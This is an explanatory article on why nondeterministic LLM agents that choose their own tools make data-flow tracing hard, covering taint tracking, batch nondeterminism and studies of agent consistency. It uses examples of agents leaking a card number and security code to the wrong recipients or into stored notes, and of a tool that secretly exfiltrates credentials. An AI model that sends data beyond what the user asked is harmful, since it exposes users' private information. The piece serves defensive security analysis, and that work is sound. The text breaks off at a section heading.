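# Why non-deterministic language models make data flow hard to trace in agents that choose their own tools

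## Agents, tool calls and the tracing of data

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and connects it to tools, which are ordinary functions for reading files, searching the web, sending messages or changing records. The model chooses which tools to call and writes their inputs. Because agents handle email, payments and customer files, the people who run them need to know where the data ends up. Computer scientists have had methods for tracing data through conventional software since the 1970s, but those methods rely on a programmer having specified in the code which function receives which data. In an agent, no programmer has specified this in advance, and the same request can lead to different tool calls from one run to the next.

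### The agent loop

A run is one execution of an agent on one request, from the first prompt to the final answer. It begins when the program sends the model its context, which is all the text the model receives for its next choice. At the start, the context holds the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model responds with a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These may form an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments.

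A tool call is therefore text like any other output. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper on the enforcement system FIDES, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain that the surrounding program recognises a tool call by its structure and is responsible for running or refusing it. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, begins its output with a special token if and only if it is going to call a tool, according to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026).

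When the reply contains a tool call, the program extracts the name and the arguments, runs the function and adds the result to the context. Then it sends the longer context back to the model. In outline:

```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + request
repeat:
    reply   = model(context)
    context = context + reply
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    result  = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
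    context = context + result
```

In a basic loop like this one, everything stays in the context. A card number that the agent read in its first step is still there when the model writes an email in its fifth. The trace is the full record, in order, of the tools called, their arguments, their results and the model's text.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code usually runs the tools. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers instead run a loop, possibly for several rounds, without involving the developer's program. The program then receives a response that lists the tools that ran and their results.

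According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model determines by default when to use tools and how many, but developers can force it to call a particular function or limit it to a subset of the tools. The November 2024 specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to language models, likewise describes tools as "model-controlled" but allows implementers to use other arrangements.

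Many applications called agents give the model less freedom than this. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) separates applications whose source code fixes the order of the steps from those in which the model picks the next step at run time. It places most existing applications in the fixed-order group, and its tracing tool was built only for that group. The difficulties described below are worst when the model picks the steps.

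### Tracing data in an ordinary program

Consider a conventional program that tells an auditor the date and amount of a payment:

```
1  record  = read_file("latest_payment")
2  date    = record.date
3  amount  = record.amount
4  message = date + ", " + amount
5  send_email("auditor@example.com", message)
```

The programmer wrote both the function call on line 5 and the variable passed to it, so anyone can trace the data backwards from that line. The message consists of the date and the amount, which come from the record. The record also holds a card number and a security code, but no line copies either into the message, so they do not reach the auditor.

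Taint tracking automates this reading. An analyst first names the sources, which are the tools or inputs that bring in sensitive or untrusted data, and the sinks, which are the calls through which data leaves the program or affects something outside it. The tracker labels data from a source and passes the label to everything the program computes from that data. Here the label passes from `record` to `date` and `amount`, then to `message`, and finally to `send_email`, where the tracker checks it against a rule.

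*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, describes the rules a tracker needs for how labels enter, how they spread and what the tracker checks. In one example, a program reads a number from a user, doubles it, adds five and jumps to the instruction at the resulting address. If the user types 20, the tracker carries the label through 40 and 45 and halts the program at the jump, because the user's input would otherwise determine which instruction runs next. Trackers can mistakenly label data that does not derive from a source (overtainting) or lose the label on data that does (undertainting). A tracker with one label for the whole payment record would overtaint the auditor's message, treating a date as if it were a card number.

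A label says who may read a piece of data or how far anyone can trust it. In one of the schemes that Costa and colleagues describe, a label is the set of permitted readers, and combined data keeps only the readers permitted for every part. Suppose the user and the auditor may both read the date and the amount, but only the user may read the card number. A message containing all three then has the label

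{user, auditor} ∩ {user} = {user},

and sending it to the auditor breaks the rule. Trust works in much the same way. A web page that a stranger could have edited is a source of untrusted data, and a rule might forbid any payment whose arguments carry that label.

In the five-line program the data itself travels to the sink, which makes the flow explicit. Data can also leak through a choice. Suppose the programmer adds a line that emails a supplier the words "please call me" whenever the amount exceeds 10,000. The email contains no figure, but a supplier who knows the rule learns something about the payment. This is an implicit flow: the source changes which call happens, or whether one happens, without appearing in the arguments. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, gave a miniature version, where x is either 0 or 1:

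```
y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0
```

No statement copies x into y. When the program finishes, y nevertheless equals x.

Denning and Denning's method was a static analysis, which examines a program before it runs. The compiler checks the flows that each statement specifies and certifies the program only if none is forbidden. The Dennings proved that every certified program is secure, but their method also rejects some secure programs, such as one that would make a forbidden copy only if x were both zero and nonzero. Any procedure that certifies only secure programs must reject some secure ones, because deciding exactly whether a program could produce a forbidden flow would require solving the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A result that includes every possible flow and some impossible ones is called an over-approximation.

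Dynamic analysis examines a program while it runs. It follows actual values along a single path, so a forbidden copy that never executes causes no alarm. It has trouble with implicit flows, because they depend partly on what the program would have done otherwise. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, a program reads x, sets y to 1 only if x is 1, and sets z to 42 either way. Nobody can tell from a single execution that y depends on x and z does not. Analysts can add static analysis to recover the branch that did not run, because that branch is in the code.

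### The same task in an agent

When an agent does the auditor's task, line 5 is replaced by one general instruction to run whatever tool the model names. OpenAI publishes a typical piece of code for this, a function that takes a name and some arguments, with branches for getting the weather and sending email and an error for anything else. An analyst can tell from this code that the agent could send an email, but not whether it will or what the email would contain. Both the choice of sink and the placement of data depend on text that does not exist until the model generates it.

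Programs have long selected functions while running. The network tool tcpdump, which Schwartz and colleagues discuss, uses the first byte of a packet to pick a printing function from a table. An analyst can list the table's entries in advance and see which byte leads to which function. An agent's tool list is also a table, so the possible sinks are often easy to list. But the rule that selects a tool is harder to analyze than tcpdump's readable lookup, because it is spread over the model's numerical weights. The arguments are also hard to trace, since the model composes them and may copy, reword, translate or omit anything in its context.

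Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACaM* that decades of security tools assume code fixes how a program's components interact, which is not true of agents that choose their own tools. They reject adapting those tools by treating the model as a box that passes every label it receives to everything it writes, because this breaks legitimate flows and still misses real problems. In the auditor's task, for example, once the agent has read the full record, an email containing only the date and the amount would carry the card number's label, and the tracker could not distinguish it from a leak.

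The older definitions of explicit and implicit flow still apply if they are broadened somewhat. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) count a flow as explicit if content from the source is recoverable from the sink's arguments, even after the model has rewritten every word. They count it as implicit if the content is absent but influenced whether the agent called a sink, or which one. By their definition, the source had implicit influence if the sink call would disappear or change in a second execution where neutral text replaced the source's result.

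It helps to keep the model's opacity apart from its randomness. Write *c* for the context and *a* for the model's next output, whether a tool call or an answer. Costa and colleagues, in their formal treatment, represent the model as a function, *a* = *M*(*c*). Such a model could be entirely opaque, and one trial would still settle what it does with a given context. The same paper describes real models as stochastic, which calls for a different expression:

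*a* ~ *P*(· | *c*)

When a language model is non-deterministic, its context determines only the probability of each possible output, and a single trial shows just one sampled output. Because every tool result is added to the context, a different output early in a run also changes the probabilities of everything after it. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) warn in *ChainFuzzer* that the sequence of tool calls can vary across runs even when the inputs are similar, and that using a different field from one tool's output can alter the later steps.

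### A payment record and four runs

Suppose an assistant has these tools:

- `read_file` returns the latest payment record, with its date, amount, card number and security code.
- `send_email` sends a message to an outside auditor.
- `post_message` writes to a company chat channel.
- `save_note` stores text, which the program puts back into the context in later sessions.

The user asks the assistant to send the date and amount of the latest payment to the auditor. The details are invented, but *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent that received almost the same request and also sent the card number and security code. In the example, `read_file` is the source and the other tools are sinks. The user and the auditor may read the date and amount, but only the user may read the rest.

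With the same code, the same file and the same request, any of these runs could occur:

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file`, `send_email` | Date and amount to the auditor |
| 2 | `read_file`, `send_email` | Whole record to the auditor |
| 3 | `read_file`, `post_message` | Date and amount to the chat channel |
| 4 | `read_file`, `save_note`, `send_email` | Date and amount to the auditor, whole record into a note; a week later, card number from the note to the chat channel |

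Only run 1 does what the user asked and nothing more. Run 2 calls the same tools in the same order as run 1, so a log of tool names without their arguments would look identical for both. In run 3, the agent selects the correct fields but sends them to the wrong readers.

Run 3 may also hide an implicit flow. The model may have chosen the chat channel because the amount was unusually large, or the amount may have had no effect on the choice and another attempt would have produced an email. The trace could be the same in both cases.

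Someone checking the email would see no leak in run 4. The leak happens a week later, when somebody makes an unrelated request and the agent copies the card number from its note. The later run never calls `read_file`. Wu and colleagues call this an indirect dependency, in which a file, database or cache carries data from one tool to another. Cai and colleagues point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracing such a dependency requires keeping the label with the text in storage.

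The example applies only to tools that do nothing beyond their descriptions. Santra and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns a forecast and also sends out the contents of a credentials file. The tool's description omits the second action, and the model receives only the description, so studying the model's choices would never reveal the leak.

Even when every tool behaves as documented, an analyst has only partial information about these flows before, during and after a run. Before the run, the analyst has the code, the tool list and perhaps the request, but no tool calls. During the run, the program has each call and its arguments before executing it, but later calls do not exist yet. Afterwards, a trace shows what happened in that run, but not what could have happened in other runs of the same request.

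## Where the variation between runs comes from

An agent can act differently on the same request for four reasons. Software picks the model's tokens partly at random. The arithmetic that produces the token probabilities gives slightly different results depending on server load. Tools and web pages return new results. The company that runs the model may also change the model.

### Sampling the next token

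A language model does not output a token directly. It computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again.

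Suppose the payment assistant has just read the record and is about to name a tool. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each tool name as one token and ignore everything else the model could write. With invented scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Next tool | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | 4 | 98.0% | 84% | 63% |
| `post_message` | 2 | 1.8% | 11% | 23% |
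| `save_note` | 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |

The odds between two tools depend only on the gap between their scores, divided by the temperature. Here `send_email` scores 2 higher than `post_message`, so the odds are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, at *T* = 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to about 55 to 1. A lower temperature makes it rarer for payment details to land in the chat channel, but no positive temperature brings the probability to exactly zero, so an analyst still has to list the same flows.

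Small chances of choosing a less likely token also add up, because the software makes a new draw for every token. If, for illustration, the most likely token had a 99% chance each time, a 100-token email would contain only the most likely tokens in about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). Most departures would change only the wording, but one just after the amount, where the model could either end the sentence or continue to the next field, might add the card number.

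Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, describe it as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to *p*. With *p* = 0.9 and *T* = 1, `send_email` alone has a probability of 84%, which is too low, but adding `post_message` brings the total to 96%. The software drops `save_note` and rescales the other two to 88% and 12%. Top-p can therefore make a tool impossible to choose, which temperature cannot. This applies only to the current context, because the scores would differ after a different payment record and `save_note` might be back in the set.

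Developers can also require a tool call to fit a schema, which lists the fields the call must contain and their types. The software then blocks any token that would break the format. This guarantees that a call to `send_email` has a text recipient and a text body, but the schema still accepts a body that leaks a card number, because the number is also text. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) likewise says of checks on an agent's output that a schema may validate structure without ensuring that the content is right. Without a constraint, even the structure is uncertain. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that a model may write malformed arguments or invent parameters the function does not have.

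The random draw is the easiest source of variation to remove. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same token. Setting the temperature to zero avoids the draw. The softmax formula would then divide by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. In the example, it would pick `send_email` every time, as long as the scores didn't change.

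### Why temperature zero does not repeat

A model's token scores can change between runs, so greedy decoding isn't always repeatable, though many test suites and evaluations treat it as if it were. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether a server processes it alone or alongside other requests.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is the standard account of the cause. It starts with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of addition can therefore change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace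 He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that a server adds the same numbers in different orders because of thread scheduling, the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) happens to run its many parallel tasks. Horace He disputes this explanation. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The low-level GPU routines that compute a model's scores, called kernels, avoid operations whose result depends on which task finishes first, so they return the same output when given exactly the same input.

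On a shared server, the input to a GPU computation includes other people's requests. Servers group requests into batches to use the GPU efficiently, and kernels divide their work according to the size of the batch, which changes as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that must add four numbers for each request and has two processors available. When there is only one request, the kernel splits the sum to keep both processors busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When there are four requests, it gives each processor whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Rounding can make the two totals differ in their last digits.

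The other requests affect only the shape of the batch. Their contents never enter the sum, so one user's data does not flow into another user's output by this route. To the user, though, the load on the server is effectively random. The account by He fits the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, in which changing the batch size, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs changed the outputs.

A difference in the last digits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from greedy decoding. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the software picked "have" instead. By the softmax formula, the score for "know" went from about 0.12 above the score for "have" to just below it. A shift of that size could not change the payment assistant's choice in the table, where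 `send_email` leads by 2, but it could reverse a choice between tools whose scores were 0.1 apart.

An agent's choice of tool can vary between runs even when one tool has a clear lead at the moment of choosing, because the text the model wrote beforehand may differ. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, the next usually followed almost at once. Comparing tokens by position probably overstates the change in meaning, since one extra word would shift every later token. Still, if an agent writes a plan before it acts, that plan becomes part of its context, and one changed word in it can alter the scores of every later tool.

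Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The number format also affects how much results vary between runs. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps so few digits that between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of an eighth. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on competition mathematics was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. On a programming test, the same model still varied by 0.37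 points in the 32-bit format. Because the team also changed the hardware, these figures include more variation than a user of a single server would see.

Outputs from commercial services also vary between runs. Atil and colleagues ran five models, now old, ten times each on eight tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. No model gave the same outputs throughout, and accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points. When the team ran one of the models on its own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were the same each time. This suggests that the variation comes from how companies serve the models rather than from the models themselves, but the team could not inspect the commercial servers and called its explanation speculation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that programming agents also vary at temperature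 zero.

*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes expressing this leftover variation as the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero. This helps in comparing services, but the analogy can mislead anyone listing possible data flows, because a true positive temperature gives every tool some chance of being chosen, while rounding can only swap tools that are nearly tied.

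### What repeatability costs

He's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

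LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second across their workloads. When they added one request that needed repeatable output to a batch of ten that did not, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput was 56% lower than with eleven ordinary requests.

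LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them by recomputing recent tokens in batches of a fixed size. Where the two versions disagree, it discards the text from that point and resumes. It checks only requests that need repeatable output, but in the prototype each round of checking briefly stalls all the other requests on the server. In the offline workload with the most disagreements, LLM-42 had to recompute about 11% of the tokens.

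CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but holds the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in a batch padded with dummy entries. This gave 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels, although the padding wastes work when traffic is light. CoRun also gives each request its own seeded random numbers, so its outputs repeat at temperatures above zero. Every output matched in a test of only 32 prompts per model, with at most 8 tokens of output for each. Zhao and colleagues also prove that outputs repeat when the model, settings, hardware and software are fixed. The guarantee does not hold if the operator changes the type of GPU, the kernel version or the number format.

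An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore have repeatable output today if it accepts a slower service.

### What commercial interfaces let developers set

Developers who rent a model have less control, and some recent models no longer let them set temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom values for either. Some of Anthropic's models have the same restriction, though Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, still accepted either temperature or top-p, according to Anthropic. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that for Claude Sonnet 5 both settings "are no longer supported and will be ignored". If a developer sends a temperature of zero through such a service, it may have no effect and produce no error.

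GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. An analyst therefore cannot see whether `send_email` was much more likely than the alternatives or only slightly more likely, and can only run the agent many times and count how often it chooses `send_email`.

OpenAI has also documented a seed setting, but it promises only a best effort at repeatable sampling, according to the blogger zansara. OpenAI also returns a `system_fingerprint` so that developers can notice when the system running the model has changed.

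Pinning a version means requesting a model by a dated name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, so that later releases do not replace it. OpenAI lists dated versions of its models up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Pinned versions also expire. The August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun an agent that depended on it.

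Other model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI pointed `chat-latest` at a newer model in August, October and November 2026. A model can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix appeared in the public changelog, but a trace that recorded only the model's name would not show it. If the payment assistant read scanned receipts, it might read the same amount differently after the fix.

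### Telling the four causes apart

The previous section wrote the output of a random model as a draw from *P*(· | *c*), where *c* is the context. Written out in full, the output is

*a* = *F*(*c*, *r*, *h*, *m*)

where *r* stands for the random numbers, *h* for the hardware, software and batch conditions, and *m* for the version of the model. Sampling changes *r*, and server load changes *h*. An update by the provider changes *m*. Tools and web pages act through *c*, because their results become part of the context.

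Runs can therefore still vary when *r*, *h* and *m* are fixed. Mandl and colleagues stress that systems such as LLM-42 and CoRun do not eliminate differences in what tools return. In the running example, the user asks about the latest payment. If a new payment arrives between two runs, `read_file` returns a different record, and even a perfectly repeatable model may then act differently.

Since October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace an agent's tools mid-session. They can also turn on an experimental feature that tells the model the current time at intervals. Runs at different times then have different contexts, even if every tool returns the same result.

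An investigator can separate some of these causes by finding the first difference between two traces. If it is in a tool's result, the outside world changed before the model did anything different. If the contexts are identical but the model's next output differs, the cause is *r*, *h* or *m*. Telling those three apart requires records that ordinary traces often lack, such as the seed, the exact model version and the batch conditions. Customers of a commercial service cannot see the batch conditions.

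### A perfectly repeatable agent

The payment assistant would have none of this variation if its weights never changed, its kernels always added in the same order, and it used either greedy decoding or a fixed seed. The same context would then always produce the same tool call. If its tools also returned the same results, someone could replay a whole run exactly.

If the copy sent the right two fields to the auditor for a payment of 9,400, it will do so again for the same request and record. But we can't tell from that run what it will do for a payment of 9,500. The agent's code contains no rule for amounts, and nobody can work one out from the model's weights. The only general way to find out is to run the copy on the new record, and there are far more possible records and requests than anyone could try.

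Small changes in wording also remain a problem. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, by da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues, lists this sensitivity separately from randomness and calls it prompt brittleness. Greedy decoding can make it worse. Suppose `send_email` scores 3.1 and `post_message` 3.0, and adding "please" to the request swaps the two scores. At *T* = 1, considering only these two tools, the probability of an email falls from about 52% to 48%. Under greedy decoding, it falls from 100% to 0%.

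The route from data to decision is equally hidden, so a post to the chat channel could still conceal an implicit flow, as in run 3 of the previous section. Repeatability makes this easier to investigate. An analyst can change only the amount and run the copy again, and any difference in its behaviour must come from that change. With a random agent, the difference could be chance. But a difference shows only that the amount mattered for that record and that request, not how it mattered or whether it would matter elsewhere.

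Now consider the reverse case, a random program with readable code. Take the five-line program from the previous section and replace its last line with a coin toss:

```
if random() < 0.84: send_email("auditor@example.com", message)
else:               post_message("payments", message)
```

Nobody can predict which call the next run will make, but an analyst can see that `message` holds only the date and the amount, that it can reach either the auditor or the chat channel, and that the card number reaches neither. Ordinary taint tracking works here because both branches are in the code.

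Randomness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the deepest part of the tracing problem, which is that no readable rule connects an agent's data to its tool calls. Randomness makes tracing harder in narrower ways. It means that a single trial can't settle what an agent does with a given context, it can keep an investigator from reproducing a leak by repeating the request, and it adds chance to every comparison between runs. Opacity makes each of these problems worse, because the odds that an agent will post a payment to the chat channel have to be estimated from repeated runs, separately for each context, whereas the coin-toss program's odds can be read from its code.

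## How much agents vary in tools, order and arguments

When researchers give an agent the same request many times, it usually calls much the same tools. The order of the calls varies more, and so do the arguments, which hold the data the agent sends out. Most published measurements use models from 2024 and 2025, but a few include models from 2026.

### Tools and arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 19 office tasks. One task was to look up Alice's address and email her that a meeting had moved, and another was to work out the value of a shop's electronics stock. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model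 or the servers running it.

Yagubyan used two measures. Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from two runs, *s* and *t*:

similarity = 1 − edits(*s*, *t*) / length of the longer list

Here edits(*s*, *t*) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. In the payment example, runs 1 and 2 both call `read_file` and then `send_email`, so their similarity is 1. Run 4 also calls `save_note`, which is one edit in a list of three, so its similarity to run 1 is 0.67.

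Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step. It divides the number of argument values the calls share by the number of distinct values across both calls. Runs 1 and 2 read the same file, so their first calls score 1. Their emails go to the same address but have different bodies, so they share one of three distinct values and score 0.33. The average for the pair of runs is 0.67.

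Across all models and tasks, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest on both (0.92 and 0.81). Llama 3.3 had the lowest tool sequence similarity (0.71), and GPT-4o had the lowest argument consistency (0.57). The final message to the user was identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

Agents varied more on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Tool similarity was 0.79 and argument consistency 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on the other tasks. Yagubyan concludes that developers would gain more from clarifying requests than from switching models. That is plausible, but the experiment compared different tasks, not clear and vague versions of the same task.

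The argument figure is hard to interpret because it counts only exact matches. "Alice" and "alice" count as different values even if the contact search ignores case, and changing one word makes an email body count as entirely different. A run that sent the auditor the same two fields as run 1 in a politer sentence would score 0.67 against run 1, the same score as run 2, which leaked a card number.

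### Order, and the models of 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in April and May 2026. The agents did 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general research tasks that involved the web, files and code. They attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

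Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports separate scores for how consistently 15 agents used the same mix of actions from run to run and how consistently they used them in the same order. The agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for the mix and between 0.58 and 0.78 for the order. Every agent scored lower on order, but the two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap means little.

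The order score uses the same formula as Yagubyan's tool similarity, yet even the best agent scores below Yagubyan's average of 0.87. This gap doesn't show that newer models vary more, because the research tasks were longer and more open-ended, and live web pages can change between runs. Within the study, though, larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

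Order affects data flow because an agent can only send what is already in its context. The payment assistant's email to the auditor can contain the card number only if the assistant reads the record before sending it. The assistant calls the same tools in either order.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, counted distinct sequences of actions instead. The agents answered 200 factual questions using three tools, to search, retrieve a page and give an answer. Over ten runs of the same question at temperature 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. The Llama model is from 2024 and the others are from 2025. No model always followed the same sequence, even with only three tools and about five steps.

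Agents were more accurate on questions where they took fewer routes across runs. Their accuracy was 82 to 87% where they took at most two routes and 41 to 65% where they took four or more. But repeating a route did not guarantee a correct answer, since 61% of Claude's wrong answers were on questions where it had been consistent. A consistent agent could likewise send the card number to the auditor in all ten runs.

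### Variation in results

Total scores can hide much of the variation between individual runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models from 2025 on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each model in two agent programs at two temperatures and repeated every task ten times per setup, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten repetitions, depending on the setup. At temperature zero, one setup with Qwen3-32B solved from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks across repetitions.

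Results on individual tasks varied far more than these totals. In one setup, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so it solved about 37% on some attempts but not others.

The same happened with a 2026 model on a task without tool calls. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records under nominally identical conditions. The runs kept similar numbers of records, 493 and 509, but their decisions differed on 94 records, about 8% of the total. Similarly, a company that found its payment assistant leaking at the same overall rate every month would not know from that rate which payments were affected.

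### Where runs diverge

In Yagubyan's traces, 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. Most had to come early because the tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging only three calls. Yagubyan suggests, based on the 60% figure, that a monitor could check only the first two tool calls. Such a monitor would miss far more in a fifty-step run, and it would also miss run 4's delayed leak.

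Mehta found that early divergence depends heavily on the model. The Llama agent had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured where runs first differed by token instead of by tool call. For DeepSWE-preview in one agent program, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of the run. Many of these differences are only changes of wording, so they don't show that the agent had begun to act differently.

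In one case, a change of wording came before a different outcome. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical, after which one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, eventually put its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference. That explanation fits the trace, but it couldn't be tested by replaying either run with only those words changed.

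### How small differences add up

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes its usual choice at each step with probability *q*, whatever happened before. It then follows its usual route through all *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ:

| Steps in the run | 95% agreement per step | 99% agreement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The agent would have to make its usual choice about 99.7% of the time at each step for 95% of twenty-step runs to follow the usual route. Runs of this length are common. On software-repair tasks, Mehta's agents averaged about 10 steps with GPT-5, 53 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82 with Gemini 3 Pro.

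In real agents, the rate of agreement varies between steps, because some steps leave little choice and others offer several reasonable options. Mehta found that questions with longer runs also had more distinct routes, as the calculation would predict, but harder questions could cause both. An agent may also leave its usual route and return, for example by reading a file twice before sending the normal email. The calculation therefore estimates how often a run will match the usual one exactly, not how often its data will end up somewhere else.

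### Is variation in arguments harmless?

Yagubyan argues that variation in arguments is benign, since argument consistency had no significant relationship with success. In contrast, when a model used similar tools each time it attempted a task, it succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 61% when its tools varied more.

This result measures whether the agent completed its task. For the email to Alice, the scoring rules listed in the paper required the agent to look up her name, write to her address and include "3pm" in the message. The contact tool also returned her phone number and company. An email that included those would also have passed, because the rules did not check for extra data. By the same standard, runs 1 and 2 of the payment example both succeed, because the auditor gets the date and amount in both.

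Rare leaks would also be hard to detect with a correlation. If one run in a hundred sent an extra field, the correlation between consistency and success would hardly change, even if the scoring rules counted that run as a failure.

There is also evidence that arguments can affect whether a run succeeds. In the Django example, both runs first called the same tool, a command line, but with different arguments, and that difference preceded the failure. This is likely with any general-purpose tool, because a command line can read, delete or upload a file under the same tool name. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the most common rule violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They did not report whether the wrong amounts varied from run to run.

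Yagubyan's finding is still useful for testing whether an agent completes office tasks, because testers can probably ignore differences in date formats and search terms. Someone tracing data has to examine every difference in the arguments, since any of them may contain a leaked card number.

### When two runs are the same for data flow

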